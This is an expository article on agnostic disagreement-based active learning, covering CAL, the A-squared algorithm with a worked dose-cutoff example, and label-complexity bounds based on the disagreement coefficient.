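# Disagreement-based active learning when no hypothesis in the class is correct

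## Learning from chosen labels when every available rule is partly wrong

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the program chooses the examples that a person will label. In ordinary supervised learning, known in this literature as passive learning, someone labels a random sample and the program fits a rule to it. An active learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, requests a label for one, and uses the answer to choose the next. The aim is to reach the same accuracy with far fewer labels.

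Choosing which inputs to label is useful when inputs are easy to collect but labels are not. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else. A crawler can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read each page to label it. To show how much work labelling can take, Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, cites the image collection ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million labels took 48,940 annotators more than two years.

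Disagreement-based active learning is a family of methods for choosing which examples to label. The learner keeps a set of candidate rules and requests a label only where they disagree. The first version assumed that one candidate was perfect. Later "agnostic" versions drop that assumption and guarantee only a result nearly as good as the best candidate's. There is also interest in using this disagreement to decide when an AI system should ask a person instead of guessing.

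### Terms

Inputs x are drawn at random from a fixed distribution D unknown to the learner, and a person can attach one of two labels to each. A hypothesis, or rule, is a function that gives every input a label. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner may consider, fixed before any labels arrive. For example, H might contain every rule that uses a straight line to split a plane into a positive and a negative side. The intended concept is the labelling the person has in mind, which may or may not be in H.

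The error rate of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

err(h) = Pr[h(X) ≠ Y],

where X is a random input and Y the label that the person gives it. The best-in-class rule h* is the member of H with the lowest error rate, and ν is that error rate. A problem is realizable if some rule in H makes no errors, so that ν = 0. In the agnostic setting nothing is assumed about how well any rule in H fits.

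Given two more numbers, ε and δ, the learner must output a rule whose error rate is at most ν + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the rule's error rate must be within one percentage point of that of the best rule in H, with probability at least 95%. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier agnostic work states its guarantees in this additive form. Such a guarantee does not limit ν itself. A method's label complexity is the number of labels it must request to meet a given ε and δ.

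Label complexity depends on how flexible H is, usually measured by its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For example, rules on a line that label everything from some cutoff upwards positive have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) estimates that passive learning needs roughly d/ε² random labels to come within ε of the best rule. In the realizable case, it needs only about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, these come to 10,000 and 100 labels.

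The surviving set V holds the rules that the learner has not yet eliminated. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two survivors differ:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h, h′ in V}.

Inputs outside the disagreement region (DIS) form the agreement region, where every remaining hypothesis gives the same label. Older papers use the terms "version space" and "region of uncertainty", but the definition of DIS has hardly changed; *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) still takes it from a 2007 paper by Hanneke.

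Symbols vary more, and two differences can mislead readers of the original papers. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) uses η for the quantity written ν here. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) uses h* for the best of all possible classifiers, which may be outside the class. Both papers also call the lowest error rate in the class its "noise rate", which is misleading because ν can be large even when the labels contain no noise.

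### When one rule is perfect

Cutoff rules on a line show how much a learner can gain by choosing which points to label. Suppose a perfect cutoff exists between 0 and 1. A passive learner with m random labels can only narrow the cutoff to the gap between its highest negative point and its lowest positive one, which has width around 1/m. It therefore needs about 1/ε labels to get its error below ε.

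An active learner can draw the same 1/ε points without labels and sort them. Their hidden labels must be a run of negatives followed by a run of positives, so the learner only has to find where they switch. It requests the label of the middle point. If that label is positive, every point above it is also positive; if it is negative, every point below it is also negative. Each label halves the points left to search, so about log₂(1/ε) labels are enough. Dasgupta points out that this binary search needs about 20 labels when the passive learner needs a million.

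Binary search requires inputs that can be sorted. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, described a method that works for any hypothesis class. Later writers call it CAL, from the initials of the three surnames.

1. Start with V = H and draw an unlabelled input at random.
2. If all rules in V give the input the same label, move on without buying a label.
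3. Otherwise buy the label and delete from V every rule that the answer contradicts.
4. Repeat until DIS(V) has probability at most ε, then output any survivor.

A perfect rule never contradicts a label, so this method never deletes it. Where all the remaining rules agree, they therefore agree with the perfect rule, and the learner can infer the label without requesting it. Any remaining rule can err only inside DIS(V), which is why the stopping rule in step 4 is safe. Cohn and colleagues also explain that, under random sampling, the chance that the next label is informative equals the probability of the disagreement region, which falls towards zero as learning goes on. Requesting labels only in that region keeps every label useful. Their example was speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling the segments is laborious.

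CAL chooses its queries without looking for the most informative one. On the line, it queries a random point in the remaining gap, while binary search queries the midpoint. If inputs are uniformly distributed and the true cutoff sits a fraction p of the way along the gap, a random query leaves on average 1/2 + p − p² of the gap, which is never more than three quarters. About fifty labels therefore bring the expected gap below one millionth, compared with 20 for binary search and a million for random sampling.

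For some classes, CAL remains correct but may save no labels. Suppose the rules are rectangles in the plane, positive inside and negative outside, and every label so far has been negative. Any unlabelled point could still lie inside a tiny rectangle that fits all the labels, so the disagreement region is the whole plane except the labelled points. Hanneke's 2014 survey uses this case to show that CAL can keep requesting the label of every new point, and will do so forever if the true rectangle has zero probability.

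### A class that cannot express an overdose

Everything above depends on step 3, which deletes a rule after one contradiction. A small example, used again in later sections, shows what this step does when no rule is perfect.

Suppose a dose x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A clinician considers doses from 0.5 to 0.9 acceptable, lower doses too weak, and higher doses overdoses. The class H contains only rules of the form "acceptable if x is at least t", for t between 0 and 1. None of these rules has an upper limit, so the intended concept is outside H. The clinician answers every question correctly.

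To find the best rule, add up the stretches of doses on which each rule goes wrong.

| Cutoff t | Doses the rule mislabels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5, and above 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5, and above 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | above 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7, and above 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9, and above 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

For any t up to 0.9, the error is |t − 0.5| + 0.1. Beyond 0.9 it is 1.4 − t, which is at least 0.4. The error is smallest at t = 0.5, so h* is the rule with that cutoff, and ν = 0.1. Its errors are all overdoses that it labels acceptable.

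Suppose the first random dose CAL queries is 0.95. The clinician correctly labels it not acceptable. Every rule with a cutoff at or below 0.95 labels it acceptable, so the learner deletes all of them, including h*. The remaining rules have cutoffs between 0.95 and 1, and they disagree only about doses in that range. Every later query therefore falls there, and every answer is "not acceptable", which pushes the remaining cutoffs up towards 1. The learner finishes with a rule that fits every label it requested, but accepts practically no dose and is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

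This happens in one run out of five. Queries below 0.5 only delete cutoffs that are too low, so the outcome depends on the first queried dose of 0.5 or more. Until that query, the whole range from 0.5 to 1 is in the disagreement region, so the dose is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, and one fifth of the range is overdose. In four runs out of five, the dose falls between 0.5 and 0.9, and the learner deletes every higher cutoff, never asks about an overdose, and closes in on t = 0.5. In the remaining run, the dose is an overdose, so the learner deletes h* and its error rate stays near 0.4 however many more labels it gets. For any ε below 0.3, no number of labels brings the failure probability δ under 0.2.

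Balcan and colleagues give the general reason. If a perfect rule exists, a single mistake on any input proves that a rule is not the perfect one, so it does not matter which inputs the learner queries. If no perfect rule exists, every rule makes mistakes, and one that does badly on the queried inputs may still be the best on the whole distribution. For example, the cutoff at 0.5 is wrong about every dose above 0.9 and right about all the others, so a learner that queries only doses above 0.9 will rank it among the worst rules in H.

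Chosen queries can mislead in a second way, even if the learner never deletes a rule. A common shortcut is to fit one rule to the labels so far, query the point nearest its boundary, and refit. Dasgupta describes data in four clumps along a line, holding 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the inputs. A first random sample probably comes from the two big outer clumps, so the fitted cutoff lands between them, in the third clump, and every later query stays in that clump. Because the learner never queries the second clump, it gets no labels showing that this clump is positive. Even with infinitely many labels, it converges to a cutoff with 5 per cent error when another has 2.5 per cent. Keeping every surviving rule as a candidate protects against this failure, because the candidates still include all cutoffs between the outer clumps and the learner can still query the second clump, but it does not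 protect against deleting h* too early.

### Misfit and noise

The dose learner failed even though every label was correct. Its error came from misfit, which arises when the intended concept is not in H. Random labeling mistakes can produce the same ν. Suppose instead that there is no upper limit, so every dose from 0.5 up is acceptable, but the clinician mislabels each dose independently with probability 0.1. The cutoff at 0.5 then disagrees with a tenth of the labels, so ν is again 0.1, but the best rule is now exactly the one the clinician has in mind.

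One-strike deletion also works badly in this case. The chance that h* survives 20 queries is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 per cent, although a late deletion does less damage than an early one because only nearby cutoffs remain by then. Balcan and colleagues observe that searching for a boundary tends to lead active learners to query the examples whose labels are often least reliable.

The two problems need different remedies. Taking the majority of several independent opinions on a dose of 0.6 will correct an occasional slip. This doesn't help at a dose of 0.95, where even a hundred opinions will all be "not acceptable" and the cutoff at 0.5 will still be wrong. In the original example, a richer class that allowed an upper limit as well as a lower one would bring ν to zero. In the noisy version, no class could predict the clinician's random slips.

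*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) distinguishes two grades of label noise. Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability, which is below one half. Under Massart noise, the probability may vary with the input but stays under a bound below one half. *REALITrees* (2026), a study of active learning with decision trees, varied misfit and noise separately. It moved the true labelling in steps from a pattern that suits trees to a diagonal boundary that they can only approximate, and then, in a separate test, flipped between 5 and 45 per cent of the labels.

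Agnostic theory does not separate the sources of error. Balcan and colleagues list misfit, randomness and adversaries as possible sources, assume nothing about which is at work, and count all the error in ν. This lets one guarantee cover every case, but it also means that ν = 0.1 is compatible both with a rule that captures the intended concept perfectly and with one that approves every overdose.

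An agnostic learner needs a slower way of deleting rules. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the requirement as shrinking the disagreement region reliably without removing the best classifier. Justifying a deletion takes a comparison over many labels, since one contradicted label is not enough evidence. On 100 random doses, the cutoff at 0.5 will make about 10 mistakes and the cutoff at 0.95 about 45, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A-squared, the algorithm that Balcan and colleagues introduced, deletes rules based on comparisons of this kind.

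## Running the A-squared algorithm step by step

A-squared, short for "agnostic active", follows the outline of CAL but deletes a rule only when there is statistical evidence that another rule is better. Balcan and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2006 and published a journal version in 2009. They described it as the first active learning algorithm that works under arbitrary noise. It assumes only that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

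### The procedure

For each rule h in H, the learner uses a random sample of labelled inputs to compute a lower bound LB(h) and an upper bound UB(h) on the rule's true error rate. The bounds must hold for every rule in H at once, except with some small probability δ.

For a finite class, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, a course handout, use a simple pair of bounds. Let |H| be the number of rules and m the number of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error rate lies within

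w = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

of its observed error rate, which is the share of the m labels that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a single rule's observed rate is far off, and a union bound adds these chances up over the class. UB(h) is then the observed rate plus the half-width w, and LB(h) is the observed rate minus w. Since an error rate has to lie between 0 and 1, the learner cuts the bounds off there.

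The size of a region means the probability that a random input falls in it. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with V = H.
2. Begin a round. Fix the region R = DIS(V) and start an empty sample.
3. Draw unlabelled inputs at random, discard any that fall outside R, and buy labels for the rest. Add them to the round's sample.
4. From this sample, compute LB(h) and UB(h) for each rule in V. These are bounds on the rule's error rate inside R.
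5. Find the smallest upper bound. Delete every rule whose lower bound is greater than it.
6. Multiply the size of R by the difference between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound. If the product is at most ε, stop and output the rule with the smallest upper bound.
7. If the remaining rules disagree on less than half of R, return to step 2. Otherwise return to step 3 and buy more labels.

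A run also ends if a new region has size ε or less, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

Step 5 deletes a rule h only when LB(h) is greater than UB(h′) for some other rule h′. In that case, h makes more mistakes than h′ inside R, even if h is as good and h′ as bad as their bounds allow.

The region R stays fixed during a round even though V shrinks, because the bounds are valid only for a random sample from one distribution, and changing R halfway would mix two. The learner therefore requests some labels for inputs on which the remaining rules already agree. Starting a new round whenever the region where they disagree has halved limits the number of these unneeded labels.

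Balcan and colleagues let the sample grow until the round ends. Each return to step 3 adds 2n + 1 labels to the n already in the sample, so its size goes from 1 to 4, 13, 40, 121 and so on. Nobody knows beforehand how many times the learner will compute bounds, and each computation has some chance of going wrong. They therefore give the k-th computation a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), which is δ/2 for the first, δ/6 for the second and δ/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many computations there are. Dividing δ in this way has a limited effect because the half-width depends on δ through a logarithm. With 101 rules and δ = 0.05, the twentieth computation needs about 73 per cent more labels than it would with the full δ to reach the same half-width.

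Step 6 differs from the published 2006 pseudocode in one detail. It multiplies by the size of R, the region the labels came from, as the proof requires. The published version multiplies by the size of the smaller region left after the latest deletions. Within a round, that region is at least half the size of R, so the published test could accept an excess error of up to 2ε. The COMS-4771 lecture slides *Active Learning* also pair the error bounds with the region the labels came from.

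The user supplies ε, δ and H, but does not have to guess ν, the error rate of the best rule in H, which is rarely known before learning starts. The simplified version by Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz requests a fixed number of labels per round and does need an upper limit on ν as an input. It instead guarantees an error rate of at most twice that limit.

### Why the agreement region needs no labels

The proof has to show that the learner never deletes h* and that the output is within ε of it. Both follow from splitting a rule's error rate into two parts. For any surviving set V and any rule h in V,

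err(h) = Δ · e(h) + (1 − Δ) · f(h),

where Δ is the size of DIS(V), e(h) is the error rate of h on inputs inside DIS(V), and f(h) is its error rate on inputs in the agreement region.

All the surviving rules give the same label to every input in the agreement region, so they all make the same mistakes there. The second term is therefore the same number for each of them, whatever that number is. When the learner compares two survivors, it cancels:

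err(h) − err(h′) = Δ · (e(h) − e(h′)).

The learner can therefore rank the surviving hypotheses using only labels from the disagreement region. A later section discusses what their errors in the agreement region mean for a user.

Suppose now that all the bounds hold, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The best-in-class rule h* starts in V. Since it has the lowest total error rate of any survivor, and the second term is the same for all, it also has the lowest error rate inside DIS(V). For any other survivor h′,

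LB(h*) ≤ e(h*) ≤ e(h′) ≤ UB(h′).

The lower bound of h* is therefore never above any hypothesis's upper bound, so step 5 cannot delete h*. The same argument applies in the next round.

Let g be the rule that the algorithm outputs when it stops. Its error rate inside R, e(g), is at most the smallest upper bound, since g is the rule with that bound. The error rate of h* inside R, e(h*), is at least the smallest lower bound. So e(g) − e(h*) is at most the gap in step 6, and multiplying by the size of R gives err(g) − err(h*) ≤ ε.

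Multiplying by Δ is also why the algorithm needs fewer labels. If the surviving hypotheses disagree on a tenth of all inputs, the learner has to compare them only to within 10ε inside that tenth. The number of labels needed for a half-width w grows with 1/w², so a half-width ten times larger requires a hundredth as many labels.

This argument proves only that if the algorithm stops, it returns a good rule. With ordinary bounds it does stop, because they tighten as the sample grows.

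### The dose example in three rounds

In the dose example, the clinician accepts doses from 0.5 to 0.9, and the best cutoff, 0.5, is wrong only about overdoses. Let H contain the 101 cutoffs 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and let ε = 0.01. To simplify the paper's schedule, the learner in the run below computes the bounds once per round, with δ = 0.05 each time. Then ln(2|H|/δ) = ln 4,040 ≈ 8.3, and m labels give a half-width of about √(4.15/m).

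After one label the half-width is about 2, so every rule's bounds are 0 and 1. An overdose as the first query made CAL delete h*, but it has no effect here. A-squared cannot delete any rule before the seventeenth label, because until then the half-width is above 0.5, which is too wide to separate even a rule with only mistakes from a rule with none.

A half-width of 0.06 requires 1,154 labels. Each observed error rate is then within 0.06 of the true one, and each bound is within 0.06 of the observed rate. The cutoff at 0.5 has a true error rate of 0.1, so its upper bound is at most 0.22. A rule whose true error rate is above 0.34 has a lower bound above 0.22, so the learner deletes it. A cutoff with an error rate of 0.34 is 0.24 away from 0.5, so in the worst case the surviving cutoffs range from 0.26 to 0.74. In a typical run the observed rates are closer to the true ones, and only cutoffs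 from about 0.38 to 0.62 survive.

Before the learner deletes anything, it sees overdoses in their true proportion, about 115 of these 1,154 doses. Each overdose counts as a mistake against every cutoff up to 0.9, so it raises their observed error rates equally and leaves their order unchanged. Overdoses favour the cutoffs near 1, but those cutoffs also reject about 460 doses between 0.5 and 0.9 that the clinician accepts.

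In the second round, the learner requests labels only for doses between 0.26 and 0.74. The clinician accepts every dose in this range from 0.5 up and rejects the rest, so the cutoff at 0.5 fits every label from this round on. Because no later query falls above 0.74, the learner never asks about an overdose again.

After another 1,154 labels, the cutoff at 0.5 has an observed error rate of 0 and an upper bound of 0.06. The learner deletes any rule with an observed rate above 0.12, including every rule whose true rate inside the region is above 0.18. The region has size 0.48, so a cutoff t has error rate |t − 0.5|/0.48 there, and only cutoffs within 0.086 of 0.5 can remain. On the grid of hundredths, these run from 0.42 to 0.58.

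The smallest lower bound is now 0, since an error rate cannot be negative, so the gap in step 6 is 0.06. Multiplying the gap by the region's size, 0.48, gives 0.029, which is still too large. In the third round the region has size 0.16 and the product is 0.0096, which is small enough for the learner to stop. It outputs 0.5, the cutoff with the fewest mistakes.

| Round | Doses queried | Size of region | Gap between bounds | Size × gap | Labels so far |
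|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1,154 |
| 2 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.029 | 2,308 |
| 3 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.0096 | 3,462 |

A passive learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes can end up with an error rate two half-widths above that of h*, because the error estimates for its chosen rule and for h* can each be off by one half-width. To guarantee ε = 0.01, it needs a half-width of 0.005. The same bound then requires about 166,000 random labels, 48 times as many as the active run uses.

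However, the active learner's three rounds, each with δ = 0.05, can fail with a total probability of up to 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the passive learner. Setting δ to a third of 0.05 in each round gives both learners the same bound. Each round then takes 1,306 labels and the total rises to 3,918, which is still 42 times fewer than the passive learner needs. The active learner must also collect more inputs than it labels. In the worst case, it draws about 10,800 doses in the main run and discards two thirds of them unlabeled.

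Both totals are large enough to guarantee the result whatever the labels turn out to be. On this particular problem, around 200 random labels would usually be enough for the cutoff with the fewest mistakes to land within 0.01 of the best, since every label near 0.5 is correct. The passive learner isn't given this information, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use it. The factor of 48 is the ratio of the two guaranteed totals, and a sharper bound would shrink both.

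The active learner's advantage grows as ε falls. For ε = 0.001, the passive total is a hundred times larger, at 16.6 million labels. After the third round, the active learner still has cutoffs from 0.48 to 0.52, and a fourth round leaves only the cutoff at 0.5. That takes 4,616 labels.

The main run guarantees that the learner's rule is within 0.01 of the best, but it does not show how good the best rule is. Only the first round takes labels from the whole range of doses, and those labels fix the error rate only to within 0.06. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one rule's error rate to within 0.01 would take about 18,400 random labels, more than five times as many as the whole run used. Balcan and colleagues point out this property in general and call it "almost contradictory". It arises because finding the better of two rules requires only the difference between their error rates.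 The part they share cancels in the proof, and the learner never measures it.

### Where the mistakes lie

The run went quickly because the best rule's mistakes were all far from its cutoff. After one round, they lay outside the disagreement region, so the rest of the run proceeded as if the best rule were perfect. With the same ν = 0.1, the algorithm can need more labels if the mistakes are closer to the cutoff.

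In the noisy version of the example, a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, so mistakes turn up in every region, however small. They also make it harder to compare two cutoffs, because a dose on which the cutoffs differ counts against the better one a tenth of the time. Each round needs about 1,800 labels to halve the region, so the four rounds take about 7,200 labels, twice as many as with misfit of the same total size.

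The learner needs even more labels if the mistakes cluster around the cutoff. Suppose the clinician is reliable except between 0.4 and 0.6, where the answers are coin flips. The best error rate is again 0.1, half of the 0.2 that is unpredictable. Every cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6 achieves this rate, so the learner has no grounds for deleting any of them, and the region cannot shrink below 0.2. The learner can stop only when the half-width reaches 0.025, which takes at least 6,600 labels in the last round alone. For ε = 0.001 that figure rises to about 660,000, because once the region stops shrinking, the number of labels grows as 1/ε², as in passive learning.

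The two theorems about cutoff rules in the 2006 paper cover these possibilities. Both apply to any distribution of inputs, and make no assumption about where the mistakes lie. In the first, ν is below ε/16. A-squared then needs a number of labels of order

ln(1/ε) · ln( ln(1/(εδ)) / δ ),

which grows roughly like the cost of binary search. The proof shows that each round needs only a fixed number of labels, apart from the part that depends on δ. While the algorithm is running, the region has size at least ε, so even if all the mistakes of h* fall inside it they make up at most a sixteenth of it. Consider the cutoffs that differ from h* on at least a quarter of the region. Each of them errs on at least 3/16 of it, and a moderate sample is enough to tell 3/16 from 1/16. These cutoffs lie at the two ends of the region and cover at least half of it, so deleting them ends the round. About log₂(1/ε)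 rounds are enough.

The condition is strict. For ε = 0.01, the best rule must be wrong on fewer than one input in 1,600. Balcan and colleagues remark that any constant above 8 could replace the 16, but this would loosen the condition by less than a factor of two. None of the three dose problems comes close to satisfying it. A-squared still ran quickly on the first because the condition allows for the worst placement of the mistakes, and the overdoses in that problem fall where they don't slow the algorithm.

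The second theorem covers ν greater than ε and gives a label count of order ν² ln(1/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The rounds shrink the region efficiently until it is about as large as ν, up to a constant. After that, the mistakes of h* may fill a large share of the region, as the coin flips did, and the learner must estimate error rates there to within about ε/ν to finish. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ν²/ε² is 100, compared with 10,000 for the 1/ε² of passive learning. The advantage over passive learning disappears when ν is close to one half. Matti Kääriäinen had already shown in 2005 that no active learner can avoid the ν²/ε² term in general, so for cutoffs A-squared's dependence on ν and ε is close to the best possible.

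### Never much worse than random sampling

If the disagreement region does not shrink, A-squared may use more labels than a passive learner, but the fallback theorem limits the excess. Let m be the number of random labels a passive learner needs, using the same bounds, to reach UB(h) − LB(h) ≤ ε for every rule h. In the dose example, m is the 166,000 from before. A-squared needs at most about 2m labels, for any class and any distribution.

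If the first region never halves, m labels bring the gap down to ε and the learner stops. If it does halve, the second round needs bounds only half as tight, which for the usual bounds takes at most m/2 labels. A third round takes at most m/4, and so on, so the total never exceeds 2m. With Hoeffding's bound, making the bound half as tight cuts the labels to a quarter, so the total is only about 4m/3.

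The factor of 2 requires computing the passive figure m with a somewhat smaller failure probability than δ, because A-squared divides δ among many computations of the bounds. The proof also counts only the labels needed in each round. Since the sample roughly triples at every return to step 3, the last batch of labels in a round can overshoot, and in a bad case the learner requests nearly three times as many labels as it needed. Smaller batches would avoid most of that excess, but the learner would have to compute the bounds more often.

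The choice of bound can matter far more than this factor. For infinite classes, the paper uses a standard formula based on the VC dimension d:

m = (64/ε²) · (2d ln(12/ε) + ln(4/δ)).

For cutoffs, with d = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 11.9 million labels, whereas Hoeffding's inequality over the 101 cutoffs gives the same precision with about 41,500. The theorems describe how the label count grows as ε shrinks, but they are a poor guide to how many labels to request.

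### Linear separators

The paper's other example is linear separators in d dimensions, a harder class than cutoffs on a line. The inputs are spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere. Each rule is a flat cut through the centre, defined by a unit vector w, and it labels x positive or negative by the sign of w · x. Two rules disagree on a share of the inputs equal to the angle between their vectors divided by π.

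If ν is below ε/(16√d), A-squared needs on the order of

d · (d ln d + ln(1/δ′)) · ln(1/ε)

labels, where δ′ is the smallest share of δ that any computation of the bounds receives. The growth in 1/ε is again logarithmic. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.01, the noise condition allows the best separator to be wrong on fewer than one input in 16,000.

The factor √d comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where most of the surface lies close to any given equator. Let r be the size of the current region, and let w* be the best separator's vector. One round deletes every separator that differs from the best one on more than 1/(4√d) of the region. Those that remain make only a small angle with the best separator, so they can disagree with it only in a thin band around its boundary, where |w* · x| is less than r/(2√d). This band covers at most r/2 of the sphere, so the region has halved.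 To halve it, the learner has to detect differences of order 1/√d, much finer than the quarter that sufficed for cutoffs, so each round needs about d² ln d labels.

The paper compares this with an active learner based on the perceptron, an older method for fitting linear separators. That learner's label count grows only in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors, but its guarantee requires a perfect separator. Tolerating a small amount of arbitrary noise thus adds roughly a factor of d to the proven bound. The slides *Active Learning* extend the result to input distributions within a constant factor of the uniform one. Neither version is very informative about an arbitrary distribution, for which a band of the same width could hold nearly all the inputs.

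### What the 2006 paper left open

Balcan and colleagues called their results a "proof-of-possibility" and listed several open questions, including how to check quickly whether an input lies in the disagreement region. With 101 cutoffs, the learner can keep track of the lowest and highest surviving cutoffs and check whether the dose falls between them. A large class may have no such shortcut, and going through its rules one by one can take far too long.

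The other questions were which classes and distributions allow savings, and whether another algorithm needs fewer labels than A-squared. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, note that the popular disagreement-based algorithms are known to be inefficient on some inputs. They give a different kind of algorithm that is competitive with the best possible one for any class of two-label rules and any distribution of inputs. Hanneke (2025) gave the broadest answer almost twenty years after A-squared, proving in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that every class benefits from active learning when no rule in it is perfect. Earlier general bounds had an extra factor in their main term, often the disagreement coefficient, which limited the proven savings to certain classes. His result removes that factor.

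## Estimating how many labels will be needed

The label counts so far came from following one run or from theorems that cover only cutoffs and linear separators. A general estimate requires predicting how fast the disagreement region shrinks for any class and any distribution of inputs. Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient θ for this purpose in 2007, and it appears in most later label bounds for disagreement-based learners.

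### The disagreement coefficient

The distance between two rules is the probability that they give a random input different labels. Let B(h*, r) be the set of rules in H whose distance from h* is at most r. Then

θ = sup over r > 0 of Pr[X ∈ DIS(B(h*, r))] / r,

where "sup", the supremum, is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. Each rule in B(h*, r) differs from h* on at most a share r of the inputs. However, different rules can differ from it in different places, so the region where they disagree can be much larger than r. The coefficient is the largest factor by which this happens.

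In the dose example, the rules within distance r of the best cutoff have cutoffs between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. They disagree on a range of doses of length 2r, so θ = 2. The overdoses do not affect θ. The definition of θ depends on labels only through which rule is h*, so anyone with a pool of unlabelled inputs can estimate θ around a given rule without labels.

Intervals on a line have a less stable coefficient. Suppose H contains every rule of the form "acceptable from a to b", and doses are again uniform between 0 and 1. If r is smaller than the width b − a, a rule within distance r must have its two ends near a and b, and the region has size at most 4r. Once r exceeds the width, a rule can reject the whole interval and accept a tiny one anywhere else, so the region covers every dose. As Hanneke shows in his 2011 paper, this gives

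θ = max{ 1/(b − a), 4 }.

The clinician's true range, 0.5 to 0.9, has width 0.4, so θ = 4. If the clinician accepted only a range of width 0.02, θ would be 50, and a learner querying at random would need about 50 labels on average to find its first acceptable dose. Until then, it would be in the same position as CAL with the rectangles.

For linear separators with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the same paper shows that θ is between (π/4)√d and π√d. When r is small, the separators within distance r of the best one disagree only in a thin band around its boundary. In high dimensions, this band covers a fraction of about 2.5√d · r of the sphere's surface, so θ is about 25 in 100 dimensions.

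The ratio can also grow without limit as r shrinks, as it does for intervals when h* labels almost nothing positive. Many papers therefore consider only values of r above some floor, such as ε. A region's probability is at most 1, so a floor of ε keeps θ at or below 1/ε.

Hanneke lists rules for bounding θ when a problem is too complicated to calculate it directly. If two distributions give every set of inputs probabilities within a factor of two of each other, their values of θ differ by at most a factor of four. For a mixture of two populations, θ is at most the sum of their separate coefficients. If two hypothesis classes are merged, θ for the merged class is at most the sum of their coefficients plus 2.

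### How the inputs change the coefficient

The √d for linear separators depends on the uniform distribution. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, measured how much larger θ can be under other distributions when a perfect separator exists. The distributions studied have a parameter s, and more negative values of s allow heavier tails, meaning more inputs far from the centre. In three dimensions, the worst-case θ is of order log(1/ε) if s > −1/4, ε^(−1/3) if −1/3 < s ≤ −1/4, and 1/ε if s ≤ −1/3. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these are about 7, 10 and 1,000.

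A large θ does not prove that many labels are needed. Sharma also describes a learner that needs only about log(1/ε) labels for every finite s, provided it can inspect an unlimited number of unlabelled inputs. It chooses queries by searching the pool for inputs close to the ones it would ideally query, rather than by disagreement.

In January 2026, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* gave the first explicit bound on θ for decision trees, which classify an input by testing one feature after another. It showed that θ is at most of order (ln n)^k for trees of height k on a dataset of n points. Since h* is unknown beforehand, the paper bounds the largest θ over all the trees in the class. The bound assumes that no path through a tree tests the same feature twice and that the data fill a regular grid.

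Both assumptions matter a great deal. If a tree may test a feature twice, it can pick out the thin slice of data where the feature equals 7 by testing whether the feature is at least 7 and whether it is at most 7. On a square grid with two features, each slice holds a share 1/√n of the points. A tree that marks one slice positive therefore differs from a tree that marks everything negative on only 1/√n of the points. Since the slices together cover the whole grid, θ is at least of order √n.

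Without the grid, θ can reach n. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated, so that all the points lie on the diagonal (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), .... A tree can then isolate any single point by testing each feature once, so every point is in the disagreement region of the trees that differ from the all-negative tree on only one point. For a million points and trees of height 2, the three orders of growth give 191, 1,000 and 1,000,000, again ignoring constants. Real features are often strongly correlated, so a practitioner should measure θ on the actual pool before relying on the smallest figure.

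### From the coefficient to a label count

Suppose the learner has deleted every rule whose error rate is more than γ above ν. A surviving rule h and the best rule h* can give an input different labels only if one of them is wrong about it. Their distance is therefore at most

err(h) + err(h*) ≤ 2ν + γ.

All the surviving hypotheses lie in B(h*, 2ν + γ), so by the definition of θ, the disagreement region has size Δ ≤ θ(2ν + γ).

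The learner now wants to halve γ. As in A-squared, a difference in error rates inside the region counts only Δ times as much overall, so the learner has to compare the survivors to within about γ/Δ there. With Hoeffding-style bounds this takes about d(Δ/γ)² labels, which is at most

d · θ² · (2ν + γ)²/γ².

While γ is larger than ν, the last factor is at most 9, and each halving of γ takes a fixed number of labels. About log₂(1/ε) halvings would be enough if this continued. Once γ is well below ν, the factor is close to 4ν²/γ², and each halving needs four times as many labels as the one before, so the last round uses most of the labels. Hanneke's 2007 bound for A-squared has this form. It is θ²(ν²/ε² + 1), multiplied by d and logarithmic factors.

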